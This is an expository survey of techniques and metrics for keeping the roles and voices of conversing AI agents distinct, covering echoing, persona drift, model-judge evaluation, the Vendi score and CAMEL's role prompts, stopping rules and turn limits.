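# Design techniques for keeping AI agents' roles and voices distinct

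## What it means for agents to keep separate roles and voices

An AI agent is a large language model that acts or converses on its own over several steps, following a designer's instructions and often using tools such as a search engine or a booking system. Designers increasingly put several agents into one conversation. One agent may bargain with another over a price, write code that another tests, or play a student for a tutoring program to teach. Each agent has a role, which is a job with its own interests and authority. It may also have a voice, which is a recognisable style, vocabulary and viewpoint. Both tend to fade over a long conversation, as an agent starts doing its partner's job or the agents start to write alike. Since about 2023, researchers have proposed techniques to counter this, from firmer instructions to programs that check every message.

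### How two agents converse

A language model predicts which token (a word or piece of a word) comes next in a text. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe how a program turns these predictions into a conversation. The program adds the predicted token to the text and has the model predict another, repeating this until the message is complete. Then it adds the other party's reply and starts again. Everything the model reads before writing a message is its context.

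The system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of the context, usually states the agent's role. Developers train models to treat these instructions differently from later ones. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) calls the system prompt's position "a particularly robust anchor" for an agent's identity, though models do not always follow the intended ranking when instructions conflict.

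After the system prompt, chat models expect each message to be labelled either "user", for the person asking, or "assistant", for the model's own replies. When two agents talk there is no person, so the program passes each agent's message to the other as if a user had typed it. For example, when a buyer agent talks to a hotel agent, the buyer's context holds the buyer's system prompt and then the whole exchange, with the buyer's messages labelled "assistant" and the hotel's labelled "user". The hotel's context holds the hotel's system prompt and the same exchange with the labels swapped. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, ran conversations this way between two copies of one model. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025), in *Echoing*, also gave each agent private tools and goals, so the agents shared only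 their messages.

The labels fit a buyer badly because they make it the assistant and the hotel the customer it is answering. Luo and Laban (2026) point out in *SPASM* that a program that gives both agents the same running transcript can also mix up who is who, because every sentence belongs to "me" in one agent's context and "you" in the other's.

### Role and voice

Suppose a buyer agent has to find a room for a traveller who can spend at most $180 a night, and a hotel agent has to fill rooms at the best rate it can get. After some haggling, the hotel agent offers a harbour-view room at $240, and the buyer agent replies, "Excellent choice! We'd be delighted to add breakfast and late checkout for $260. Shall I confirm your reservation?" The buyer agent is now speaking for the hotel, so when the hotel agent accepts, neither agent is representing the traveller.

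Shekkizhar and colleagues, who collected real transcripts of this kind, call it echoing when an agent drops its assigned identity and takes on its partner's. In a related failure, role flipping, an agent takes over its partner's job, as when an assistant starts giving the instructions.

In another version of the conversation, the buyer's system prompt specifies short, blunt messages and the hotel's specifies warm, elaborate ones. By the tenth message the buyer agent is writing, "Thank you so much for this thoughtful offer! While I truly appreciate the harbour view, $180 remains my client's limit." The hotel agent answers, "Thank you so much for your thoughtful reply! While I truly appreciate your budget, $210 remains our lowest rate." Both agents are still doing their jobs, one holding the price down and the other holding it up, but without the names a reader could tell them apart only by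 the numbers.

The problem in the first conversation was role, and in the second it was voice. An agent can also depart from its role while keeping its voice. Maliha, Pramanik and Jha (2026), in *ATC*, give the example of a verifier that begins planning. Such a verifier could still write in exactly the dry tone its designer asked for.

Published definitions do not always separate role from voice. Shekkizhar and colleagues count an agent as echoing if its "language or decisions" match its partner's identity. Their count can therefore include both a buyer that gives away its client's money and a buyer that only talks like a receptionist. Personas make the distinction harder to draw because they can make voice part of the role. A persona is a written description of a character's traits, background and manner that an agent has to enact. An agent playing a struggling student, for example, has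 to sound like one. Researchers call the gradual loss of such a character over a conversation persona drift.

Agents' voices merge readily. *LLM Agents in Interaction* (2024) gave agents either a creative or an analytical persona. When the agents wrote stories alone, a simple classifier using counts of word types told the two personas apart 98.5% of the time. That fell to about 66% after creative and analytical agents had worked together. *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner* (2025) found that two agents instructed to write differently made increasingly similar grammatical choices as they talked.

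Giving agents opposing roles does not prevent their voices from converging. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of different models argue for and against a policy. The models still drew each other's styles closer, and some changed far more than others.

Some convergence between voices is ordinary, since people also adapt to each other's speech. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) reports that models with only basic training on text often converge more than people do, while larger models and those further trained to follow instructions converge less. A sensible aim is therefore probably a voice that is distinct enough for its purpose, even if it adapts somewhat.

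### Why agents slip

Nobody has settled the cause. Researchers have put forward three explanations, and all of them could be true at once.

An agent's role text has a fixed length, while the conversation keeps growing. A 200-word system prompt makes up half the context after 200 words of conversation, but only a twentieth after 3,800. Maliha and colleagues hypothesise that this imbalance leads an agent to imitate the functions that other agents perform in the shared text.

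Li and colleagues looked for the effect in the model's attention, the weights it gives to all earlier tokens when producing a new one. These weights add up to 1. If attention were spread evenly, the system prompt's share would equal its length divided by the length of the context, and would fall smoothly as the context grew. In one of Meta's Llama 2 models, the share instead stayed nearly level while the agent wrote a message and dropped sharply between messages.

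Agents also became worse at following instructions over a similar span. The researchers gave one agent an instruction such as "Always reply in French", asked it a test question at each round (one message from each side), and had a program score the answer. Obedience fell markedly within eight rounds. The agent also began to follow its partner's instruction, which it had never read and could only have picked up from the partner's messages.

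Li and colleagues acknowledge that falling attention was only correlated with falling obedience. Their next experiment is better evidence of a causal link. When they forced attention back towards the system prompt, the agent followed the prompt more closely but lost some accuracy on a general-knowledge test.

The problem persists in models newer than Llama 2, which dates from 2023. *ContextEcho* (2026) covers long coding sessions with 23 frontier models from 10 organisations and finds persona drift across model families, large in some models and slight in others. Compaction, which replaces a long history with a shorter one, did not reliably reset the drift. This fits poorly with the proportion account, because if length alone caused the drift, compaction should have helped, unless the shortened history preserved the drifted manner.

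Training may also make it harder for models to stay in role. Developers train them above all to be helpful assistants, but an agent may have to play a buyer, a patient or a confused student. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) tested this with models playing users. The simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replies that it does not know and asks the user for the answer. A real user would be unlikely to supply it. Across 2,000 such exchanges, GPT-4o, the better assistant of the two models, stayed in the user's role only 39% of the time, compared with 80% for the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

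When Llama 3 8B was trained as an assistant, it kept the user's role 63% of the time. A version that Naous and colleagues trained on the human side of real conversations kept it 94% of the time. Both versions share the same underlying model, so architecture alone probably doesn't explain the assistant version's lower rate.

Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, connect the effects of training and conversation length. They had a model reflect on the same dialogues from the user's side and from the assistant's, and took the average difference in its internal activations as a "user" direction. Pushing the model along that direction made its messages shorter and more casual. Without that push, the user signal weakened as the conversation went on, under all four persona prompts they used. Most of the work was on one modest-sized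 model, Qwen 3.5 9B.

Training would also explain why the invented buyer turned into a hotel clerk rather than the clerk into a buyer, since developers train models to behave much like a clerk who welcomes, suggests and confirms. But training cannot be the full explanation, because in *ContextEcho* the persona that drifts is the assistant's own.

A slip may also make further slips more likely. A language model given a few examples of a pattern will, as Shanahan and colleagues put it, "carry on in the same vein", and later text can override the brief character sketch at the top of the context. Once the buyer has written one message as hotel staff, that message is an example for both agents. A person at the front desk would have questioned the message, but the hotel agent played along, so both agents now treat the buyer as the one selling rooms.

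The evidence here is by analogy. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running sum and altered the history to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors the history contained, the more errors the models made later. This happened in larger models too, but not in models that reason at length before answering. If echoing worked the same way, reasoning should nearly eliminate it, but Shekkizhar and colleagues found that it does not.

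In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) measured persistence by adding the probability that a behaviour present in one answer recurs in the next to the probability that a behaviour absent from one answer stays absent. The sum is 1 if the previous answer makes no difference. It averaged 1.31, with refusals to answer near 1.6 and factual errors near 1.1. But the researchers had placed similar questions next to each other, and a model that refuses one question will probably refuse a similar one whatever the history. The effect shrank when they shuffled the topics, which would be expected whether the earlier answers or the similarity of the questions caused it. None of these tests involved two agents with separate roles.

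### What goes wrong when they slip

An agent that negotiates for somebody has a principal, the person or firm whose interests it serves. When an agent negotiating a booking echoes the other side, its principal gets worse terms. The damage is easy to miss because the booking still goes through, so a system that counts completed bookings records a success.

When an agent in a team steps out of its role, the team loses a check on its work. A verifier that starts proposing plans may propose good ones, and each message will look sensible by itself, but no one has verified the plan. Maliha and colleagues note that later agents may then treat the out-of-role message as settled. Voice hardly matters here, since a tester that sounds like the planner does no harm if it runs the tests.

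If a simulated beginner gradually starts answering like an expert, a usability test with that beginner is meaningless, as Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) observe in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*. Simulated users who are all patient, articulate and cooperative also make the system they test look better than it is. When Naous and colleagues had GPT-4o solve coding and mathematics problems for simulated users, it scored 74.6% with another copy of GPT-4o playing the user and 57.4% with a model trained on how people really write.

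### Where a technique can act

The techniques differ in which part of the system they change. Some change the instructions by giving a fuller account of the role or a more vivid persona, adding a short role reminder during the conversation, or repeating the whole role text (re-injection). Others change the message, either by making the agent fill in fixed fields or follow a document format (a structured message) or by checking what it has written before anyone else reads it. A designer can also relabel the conversation history from each agent's own side, or cut it down to what that agent's job requires (context isolation). The agents can run on different models. The designer can also decide how many turns a conversation may last, who may talk to whom, and whether an orchestrator (an agent or program that assigns the work and collects the results) stands between them. Retraining a model or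 altering its attention requires access to its internals, which designers who rent a closed model from its developer don't have.

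## How role-keeping and distinct voices are measured

To test a technique, researchers have to measure how well agents keep their roles or voices, but there is no standard way to do this. Some search the messages for telltale words. Others question the agents, test whether a program can identify who wrote each message, or have a second language model read the conversation.

### Words in the wrong agent's message

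The easiest measure works only when agents have to follow a format. In CAMEL, an early two-agent system, a "user" agent begins its orders with "Instruction:" and an "assistant" agent begins its answers with "Solution:". Das, de Langis and colleagues (2024), in *Under the Surface*, searched CAMEL's conversations for these two words. They counted a role flip when a message had only the other agent's word. They treated a message with both words as in role, and a message with neither as an interruption.

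By this rule, 2.94% of the conversations contained a flip. In one, an agent playing an accountant was directing an agent playing an actor. In its fourth message, the accountant apologised for a supposed error and asked the actor to repeat the last instruction. In its fifth, it wrote "Solution: I will enter all the expenses", and the actor replied, "Next request, please." The rule counts the fifth message as a flip but the fourth only as an interruption, although the accountant was already confused about which agent was giving the instructions.

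The count would miss an agent that took over its partner's job without using its partner's label. There could be many such cases, since 26% of the conversations contained an interruption. Flips were also more common in those conversations, at 8.22%. The labels also don't measure voice, because two agents with different labels can write identical prose.

### Model judges

Most conversations have no such labels, so researchers often give the transcript to another language model, called a model judge. Shekkizhar and colleagues gave GPT-4o each whole conversation and a description of both roles. GPT-4o then labeled whether echoing had occurred, which agent was at fault and which message was the first faulty one. For hotel bookings, the description listed warning signs such as a customer agent writing "Our hotel offers" or "We look forward to welcoming you".

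To check the judge, the researchers had people label 150 conversations, aiming for equal numbers that the judge had flagged and passed. People and judge agreed on 91.1%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa removes it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

When about half the cases are positive, chance agreement is about 0.5, so κ = (0.911 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.82. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

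The study also reports 86.7% precision (the share of the judge's flags that people confirmed) and 95.1% recall (the share of conversations people called echoing that the judge flagged). These percentages probably come from only part of the set of 150 labelled conversations. No whole number out of 150 gives 91.1%, but 82 out of 90 does, and the other figures also fit a total of 90. If so, people confirmed 39 of the judge's 45 flags, and the judge missed two of the 41 conversations that people called echoing.

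The labellers were fellow AI researchers who followed the same instructions as the GPT-4o judge. Their agreement with GPT-4o is good evidence that it applies the definition much as people do. It is not evidence that a definition mixing language with decisions is the right one.

The measured rate of echoing changes with the judge. On a sample of 100 conversations from each domain, GPT-4o found echoing in 28.0%, GPT-4.1 in 46.2%, and two other judges in 38.3% and 40.9%. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 agreed on 79.6% of the conversations. These figures imply that GPT-4.1 flagged about 19% of the sample that GPT-4o passed, while GPT-4o flagged only about 1% that GPT-4.1 passed, so the two differ mainly in strictness. If one judge scores two techniques, the comparison may well hold under a different judge, but the rates themselves will change.

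Shekkizhar and colleagues infer from GPT-4o's leniency that their published rates may be too low. But human labelers found slightly fewer cases than GPT-4o did, which gives this inference little support. If GPT-4o made errors at the same rates in the sample where it flagged 28.0%, the true figure there would be about 27%. GPT-4.1 may have raised many false alarms, though the study reports no human check of its verdicts.

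False alarms matter most when the failure is rare, because they can make a successful technique look only partly successful. Luo and Laban used a different judge, Qwen-Max, and people confirmed 97.4% of its flags in a sample where echoing was common. They then ran the judge on conversations in which each agent had received the history relabelled from its own perspective. It flagged 3% to 24% of these, depending on the pair of models, although human annotators found no echoing.

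Luo and Laban's two annotators agreed on 92% of a 200-conversation sample, with a kappa of 0.72. Their agreement was slightly higher than in the Salesforce study, but their kappa was lower because kappa discounts agreement expected by chance. Most of their conversations contained no echoing, so two people answering "no" nearly every time would often have agreed by chance.

A model judge also needs to recognise which speaker a line suits. *PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on dialogue from novels, scripts and video transcripts. The best model identified the speaker about 69% of the time, compared with 90.8% for people. Models have improved a great deal since August 2025, and a hotel clerk is easier to recognise than a character in a novel, so 69% probably understates how well today's models can judge echoing. The result is still a reason to want human labels for each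 new kind of conversation.

### Questions outside the conversation

A researcher can ask an agent about itself instead of judging what it wrote. Luo and Laban asked an agent the same three questions before its conversation began and at intervals afterward. One was "What motivates you at this stage of your life?" Each time, the program made a separate call to the model with the same system prompt and the history so far. It left the questions and answers out of the conversation, so the measurement did not disturb it.

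An embedding model then turned each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning in similar directions. Drift is one minus the cosine of the angle between the first answer's vector and the later one's:

drift = 1 − cos(first answer, later answer)

Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If the first answer's vector is (4, 3) and the vector after ten messages is (3, 4), multiplying the matching numbers and adding gives 12 + 12 = 24. Both vectors have length 5, so the cosine is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, and the drift is 1 − 0.96 = 0.04. If the vector after twenty messages is (0, 5), the cosine is 15/25 = 0.6 and the drift has grown to 0.4. Drift ranges from 0, when the vectors point in the same direction, to 2, when they point in opposite directions.

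However, embeddings that point in opposite directions do not necessarily represent opposite opinions. An embedding model may place "I cope by talking to friends" and "I never talk to friends" close together because they share most of their subject matter. A change in a persona's answers is also not always a fault. A persona that began the conversation anxious about losing a job could reasonably describe its state of mind differently after some reassurance.

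A more serious problem is that an agent may still describe its character correctly after it has stopped acting like it. *Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by having seven models play people with different intensities of ADHD. It used a clinical questionnaire with one version for the person and another for an observer, both scored from 0 to 36. Between a third of the way through the conversation and its end, the self-ratings of agents playing the most intense persona rose by 0.20 points, while the ratings from model judges who read what those agents had said fell by 3.50.

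The models' self-descriptions also look doubtful because, in a single-message version of the experiment, models with no persona gave themselves an average of 14.7 points, while the judges gave their writing 2.2. A steady answer to a probe question is therefore weak evidence that an agent is still in character.

### Questionnaires filled in by observers

The observer's version is closer to what a designer cares about, because it scores behaviour. Leins and colleagues used 18 items from the same family of questionnaires, each scored from 0 to 3, for a total of 0 to 54. Four model judges scored these items after every four messages, seeing only those messages and not the persona description. The researchers averaged the four judges' scores on each item and added up the averages.

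They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from the conversations rather than the judges. It was 0.90 for a single judge and 0.97 for the average of four. The second figure follows from the first, because if one judge has reliability r, the average of k judges has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), which is 0.973 for r = 0.899 and k = 4. As usually defined, the version of the ICC they chose is unaffected by constant differences in strictness, so it would be just as high if one judge scored every conversation five points above another.

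Four judges can also agree and all be wrong. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues had five psychologists rate 20 texts with the observer questionnaire, and the psychologists' average scores closely matched the model judges' (ICC 0.95). But the texts were single accounts of a working day, most written to show high, moderate or low symptoms, and such large differences are easy to rank. In the long conversations, the judges' agreement with one another fell over time, from an ICC of 0.83 to 0.69.

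*LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026), a follow-up to *Stable Personas* by the same group, points out that an observer score may also fall just because the conversation offers fewer chances to show the persona. A student chatting about lunch, for example, has little occasion to lose track of an assignment. When scripted questions kept raising relevant tasks, the decline for the most intense persona was 97% smaller. The persona may have been present all along, or the questions may have revived it.

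### Telling agents apart

To test whether two agents sound different from each other, a researcher can hide their names and see whether a program can still identify which agent wrote each passage. None of these other measures shows that difference.

Luo and Laban did this for whole conversations. They joined up everything a persona-playing agent said in a conversation, embedded the text, and looked up the K most similar conversations in the collection. The attempt counted as a success if at least one of those K featured the same persona:

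Acc@K = conversations with a same-persona match among their K nearest / all conversations

With K = 1, the score ranged from 0.50 to 0.99 across pairs of models, compared with 0.02 with shuffled persona labels. The full collection had 500 personas with ten conversations each, and chance across all 500 would be about 0.002. A chance level of 0.02 fits about 50 personas, so the test was probably easier than the size of the collection implies.

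The bigger problem is that the personas differed in what they talked about. One might want advice on retirement and another on a divorce, and a program can match two conversations about retirement from the topic alone. An agent that had picked up its partner's way of speaking would still be easy to match as long as it stayed on its subject.

*Point of Order* (2025) trained a classifier to identify which participant in a civic meeting had produced a single utterance, then applied it to agents imitating those participants. A separate measure, the "fool rate", tests how convincingly an agent imitates one particular speaker. An agent could score well on the fool rate while several agents in the same meeting remained hard to tell apart. The results may overstate the classifier's accuracy, because the researchers balanced the data by copying utterances from participants who spoke less before splitting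 it into training and test sets, so the same utterance could appear in both.

A judge can't always tell even human speakers apart. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), a model judge read 1,196 human debates with the speaker labels removed. It attributed lines correctly 82% of the time when there were two speakers, and less often when there were more. If a judge scores around 80% on a similar test with two agents, the agents might be as distinct as two human debaters. But they might differ only in their positions, like the buyer and hotel agents whose prices alone identified them, so a test of voice should hide such clues first.

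Stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, measures voice by counting features such as sentence length or types of word. *Do language models accommodate their users?* used such features to test whether a reply resembles the partner's writing more than a randomly sampled control does. Without a control, similarities between any two English messages would look like convergence. The results varied by feature, so a single average can hide the fact that agents' vocabulary has converged but their sentence structure has not.

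### The Vendi score

A researcher studying more than two agents may want a single measure of the whole group's variety. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) borrows one from ecology, the "effective number" of species, which biologists calculate from the mix of species in a habitat. A forest with ten species has an effective number close to 1 if nearly all its trees belong to one species.

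The Vendi score does the same for texts, starting from how similar they are. The researcher scores each pair of texts from 0, for nothing in common, to 1, for identical, and puts the n × n results in a table. Dividing the table by n and taking its eigenvalues (numbers that summarise how the similarities group together) yields n values, λ₁ to λₙ, which add up to 1. The score is the exponential of their entropy, a measure of how evenly the total is spread:

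Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

For two messages with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. The score is 2 if the messages have nothing in common (eigenvalues 0.5 and 0.5) and 1 if they are identical (eigenvalues 1 and 0). At a similarity of 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1 and the score is 1.38, which means the pair has somewhat more than one message's worth of variety.

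Average dissimilarity, an alternative to the Vendi score, levels off as variety grows. For two, four and eight equal groups of texts with nothing in common between groups, it rises from 0.5 to 0.75 to 0.875, while the Vendi score rises from 2 to 4 to 8. The Vendi score's drawback is computing time, which grows roughly with the cube of the number of texts in the general case, according to *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026).

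The similarity function determines what the score measures. If the function compares topics, the score measures variety of topics, so a researcher interested in voice needs a function that compares style. Friedman and Dieng also advise pairing the score with a measure of quality, since agents that wrote varied nonsense would score very well.

A high score also doesn't mean that the agents differ from one another, because five interchangeable agents could each produce the same wide mix of messages. *More Is Not More* (Yao, 2026) compares two groups of texts by scoring them together and subtracting the weighted average of their separate scores. Applied to two agents, this measure would give 0 if both repeated the same stock of messages. It would give 2 − 1 = 1 if each repeated a single message and the two messages had nothing in common.

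Yao used this method to compare experimental conditions rather than agents, and had to make two corrections that would also apply to agents. Larger samples get higher scores, so Yao cut every sample to the same size. Two random halves of one condition differed by about 4.0 through sampling noise alone, so Yao counted only the excess over that. Yao had also reduced each response to its bare opinions beforehand, so the results measure viewpoint rather than manner.

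### Why the scores disagree

Task completion rate is a poor measure of role-keeping because an echoing agent can still close a deal. In the Salesforce study, Shekkizhar and colleagues looked for echoing only in the 93% of conversations that ended in a completed transaction.

Two of their transcripts show that a conversation can do well on one of completion, language and outcome and badly on another. In one, a hotel agent offers late checkout for an extra $20, bringing the room to $160. The customer agent replies that it has "saved that offer for you" and asks if it can help with anything else, and the hotel agent books the room at $160. The customer prompt printed with the study sets a budget of $150. It adds a point for each dollar under budget, deducts a point for each dollar over, and adds five points for Wi-Fi and three for late checkout. If that prompt applied here, the $140 room without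 late checkout would have earned 15 points, and the actual booking earned −2.

In the other transcript, a dealer agent asks $35,500 for a car and $500 more for a backup camera. The buyer agent answers like a salesperson, "I can include the backup camera for you", but names a total of $35,000, which the dealer agent accepts. The study presents this as echoing too, although the buyer got $1,000 off the combined price. A designer who wants to protect the client's money should score the terms of the deal as well as the language.

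A model can also score well on fidelity to each persona but poorly on variety across personas. In *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026), Xiao, Zhang and colleagues had eight models answer a personality questionnaire as 1,144 characters. The models that followed the assigned traits most faithfully produced the most polarised populations, made up of caricatures. In those models, characters assigned high and low levels of a trait differed by more than six standard deviations, where psychologists would call a difference of two huge.

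Scores from different measures therefore can't be compared directly. CAMEL's 2.94% and the Salesforce judge's 28.0% are both shares of conversations, but the first is based on a misplaced word and the second on a judgement about language and perspective. Even related questionnaires can give very different results. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues had judges rate everything an agent had said so far, so its vivid early messages continued to affect the scores, which fell by 3.5 points out of 36 for the most intense persona. Leins and colleagues had judges rate only the latest four messages, and scores without any intervention fell by about 20 points out of 54. The models and conversation lengths also differed, so it's impossible to tell how much of the gap came from drift and how much from the choice of what the judges read.

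## CAMEL: role instructions, stopping rules and turn limits

The simplest way to keep two agents in their roles is to tell each one its role and forbid it to take the other's. Li, Hammoud and colleagues (2023) presented the first widely used system of this kind in *CAMEL*. It ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, now long out of date, but other researchers soon adopted the design. *Mindstorms in Natural Language-Based Societies of Mind* (2023) reused CAMEL's prompts to study how agents cooperate and fail. ChatDev, a later programming system, contains a copy of CAMEL-AI's *role_playing.py* (2023), the file that runs the conversations. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested how much damage one faulty agent does in CAMEL and five other systems.

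### The two prompts

A person gives CAMEL an idea and two roles. In the paper's main example, the idea is a stock-trading bot, the "assistant" is a Python programmer and the "user" is a stock trader. Another agent, the task specifier, first turns the idea into a specific task, which is to build a bot that monitors social media for comments about a stock and trades based on whether they are positive or negative. Li, Hammoud and colleagues added this step because agents need a specific task, which a person without expertise may find hard to write.

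The trader agent then gives one instruction at a time and the programmer agent answers each with a solution. If M is the list of all instructions and solutions so far, U the user agent and A the assistant agent, each step is:

next instruction = U(M)

next solution = A(M, next instruction)

The program adds the new pair to M and repeats. The person writes nothing more, so the designer can influence the agents' behaviour only through their initial prompts.

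Li, Hammoud and colleagues wrote each agent's prompt as though its partner were speaking. The programmer's prompt begins "Never forget you are a Python Programmer and I am a Stock Trader", which tells the agent both roles. The next instructions are "Never flip roles! Never instruct me!" The researchers added them because the assistant agent (here, the programmer) would sometimes start giving instructions, which the user agent (the trader) then followed. The trader's prompt has the same structure but replaces "Never instruct me!" with "You will always instruct me".

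Other clauses set the form of the messages. The assistant must begin with "Solution:", to keep its answers in one format, and must be specific, which discourages empty promises such as "I will do something". It must end with "Next request.", which keeps the conversation going. It must also decline anything it cannot or should not do, and explain why. The user must write "Instruction:" and then "Input:", a layout common in data for training models to follow instructions, because the researchers wanted to train models on the results. When the user judges the task complete, it must reply with only a fixed code word, because the agents might otherwise keep thanking each other indefinitely.

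These clauses define the agents' roles but specify almost nothing about their voices. A version for programming tasks required declarative sentences in the simple present, but this gave every programmer agent the same style.

### What still went wrong

Li, Hammoud and colleagues report four failures. One was role flipping, as when the user agent offered access to a folder of translated documents and the assistant replied with its own "Instruction:", asking for the first document. The user agent then apologised, saying that as an AI language model it could not see the documents. In the other failures, the assistant repeated the user agent's instruction, promised to act but didn't, or joined the user agent in an endless exchange of thanks and goodbyes. In one such exchange, an agent wrote that they seemed to be stuck in a loop, but the goodbyes resumed a few messages later.

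The researchers did not compare prompts with and without the ban on flipping, so how much it helped is unknown. They mainly evaluated the finished solutions, which can be good even if the agents swapped roles while producing them. People preferred CAMEL's solution to a single answer from GPT-3.5 Turbo in 76.3% of comparisons and the single answer in 10.4%. But GPT-4, a stronger model, had first condensed each CAMEL conversation into a solution, so some of the preference may have been for GPT-4's writing.

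### Rules for ending a conversation

Besides the prompts, CAMEL has five rules that end a conversation:

- The user gives no instruction for three rounds.
- The assistant gives the user an instruction.
- The user sends the code word for a finished task.
- Either agent reaches the model's limit on tokens.
- The conversation reaches 40 messages.

The researchers centred their analysis on AI Society, a set of 25,000 conversations that paired 50 assistant occupations with 50 user occupations on ten tasks each. The second rule, which stopped a conversation when the assistant gave an instruction, ended more of these conversations than anything else, even though every assistant's prompt contained "Never instruct me!" In the programming conversations, the token limit was the most common cause because code uses many tokens.

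The researchers also tried dropping the required "Solution:" and "Next request." from the assistant's prompt. Fewer conversations then ended with the assistant giving an instruction, and more ended with the code word, but the assistant made more empty promises. Perhaps "Next request." had kept conversations going after the work was done, which led the assistant to start giving instructions. Giving both agents a list of subtasks at the start had similar effects.

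A rule that stops the conversation when the assistant gives an instruction limits the effects of a role flip but cannot prevent one, because the assistant has already written the message. Stopping keeps the user from obeying and the reversed conversation from continuing, but it leaves the task unfinished. That is acceptable for researchers generating 25,000 conversations, who can discard the failures, but not for a traveller who still needs a room after their buyer agent starts acting for the hotel.

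### When the flips happened

The same rule probably distorted the later count by Das and colleagues, who found a flip in 2.94% of AI Society conversations. All of these flips were in the user agent's messages, and Das and colleagues suggest that confusing replies from the assistant caused them. But CAMEL stopped a conversation as soon as the assistant gave an instruction, while a user agent could go three rounds without giving one. If the program left the assistant's instruction out of the saved conversation, the 2.94% would exclude flips by the assistant, which were apparently the more common kind.

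Das and colleagues rarely found the remaining flips in the first six messages, and conversations with a flip averaged 20.1 messages, compared with 14.4 across the whole set. They see this as a sign that models have trouble holding a role over a long exchange. The difference in length is weak evidence for that, because a longer conversation has more messages in which a flip could occur.

Suppose every message had the same small chance of being a flip, however late it came. A conversation of 30 messages would be about three times as likely to contain one as a conversation of 10, so long conversations would be over-represented among those with flips. If μ is the average length of all conversations and σ their standard deviation (a measure of how widely the lengths vary), then:

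average length of conversations with a flip ≈ μ + σ²/μ

With μ = 14.4, a standard deviation of 9 gives 14.4 + 81/14.4 ≈ 20.0, almost exactly the reported figure. That spread is plausible when conversations can run to 40 messages. A flip may also lengthen a conversation, because confused agents take longer to finish.

The rarity of early flips is more persuasive. If the chance of a flip were the same at every message and nearly all conversations lasted at least six messages, about two-fifths of the flips (6/14.4) would fall within the first six. Fewer did, so the risk seems to rise after the opening. Shekkizhar and colleagues likewise found that echoing in their negotiations began at about turn 7.6 on average. CAMEL's agents, though, may have been losing their roles or simply running out of work.

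In conversations that had both a flip and an interruption (a message with neither agent's label), the interruption came first 88.8% of the time. The published rates imply that about 1.1% of conversations without an interruption contained a flip, compared with 8.22% of those with one. Length confounds this comparison too, but a missing label would be a warning sign that a program could easily check for.

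Role flips were about ten times as common for some occupations as for others, with web developer and accountant at opposite ends. Each user occupation appeared in 500 conversations, about 15 of which would have a flip at the overall rate. By a rough calculation, chance alone could produce a fourfold gap between the highest and lowest of 50 occupations, so a tenfold gap is probably partly real. Das and colleagues report that differences in average length do not explain it, and nobody has shown what does.

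Some conversations recovered after a role flip. In one, a user agent playing a social media manager copied out a zoologist agent's list of guest speakers under the label "Solution:". The zoologist agent then moved on to the next part of the task, and the manager agent went back to giving instructions. A rule that ended every conversation at the first flip would have stopped this one before it recovered.

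### What a turn limit buys

A cap on length can end a conversation without any need to detect a role flip. Li, Hammoud and colleagues set CAMEL's 40-message cap mainly to control cost, which they note grows with the square of the conversation's length. The model has to read all the earlier messages to write each new one, so a 20-message conversation involves 190 readings of earlier messages and a 40-message conversation involves 780, about four times as many. Few conversations reached the cap, and it served mostly as a safeguard in case the other rules failed.

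Model providers now charge less for text that a model has recently read. *TurnCost* (2026) calculates that ignoring this discount overstates the cost of a coding agent's run about sevenfold. Even with the discount, the number of turns accounted for 84% of the variation in cost between runs (on a logarithmic scale), while the amount of text that tools returned accounted for 4%. *More with Less* tested turn limits on single coding agents. One limit was the number of turns within which three-quarters of unrestricted runs had finished. It cut costs by 24% to 68%, with little effect on the share of problems solved.

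A turn cap also limits how long one agent can influence another. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) had one agent try to change another's position under a cap of 8, 16, 32 or 64 turns, counting each agent's session as one turn. With each increase in the cap, the second agent's position shifted substantially in a larger share of runs. However, every condition except the 16-turn one had only 3 to 15 runs. The first agent was also trying to persuade the second, whereas a hotel agent that draws a buyer into its way of talking isn't trying to.

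Some tasks seem to need very few messages. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026), two copies of GPT-5.1 negotiated a job offer covering several issues, such as salary and start date. With caps of five to nine messages in total, they reached a deal 98% to 100% of the time. A designer could therefore end many negotiations before echoing typically begins. But a hurried agent might concede too much, and the deal rate doesn't measure that.

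The same agents did far worse when the limit was in seconds. They closed 4% of deals when they knew only the total time at the start, and 32% when each message came with the time remaining. Sehgal and colleagues found that repeating the original limit at every turn did not reliably help. A designer who imposes a cap should probably keep telling the agents how much is left.

### What it costs

Turn limits can end long tasks before the agent finishes. In *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (2026), a 24-turn cap cut off seven of ten runs on the hardest tasks, even when the agent had its full history. The agent had completed 83% of the work on average. *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026) found that some coding attempts became correct only after further revision, which an early stop would have prevented. Allowing more turns did not by itself keep agents from stopping too soon.

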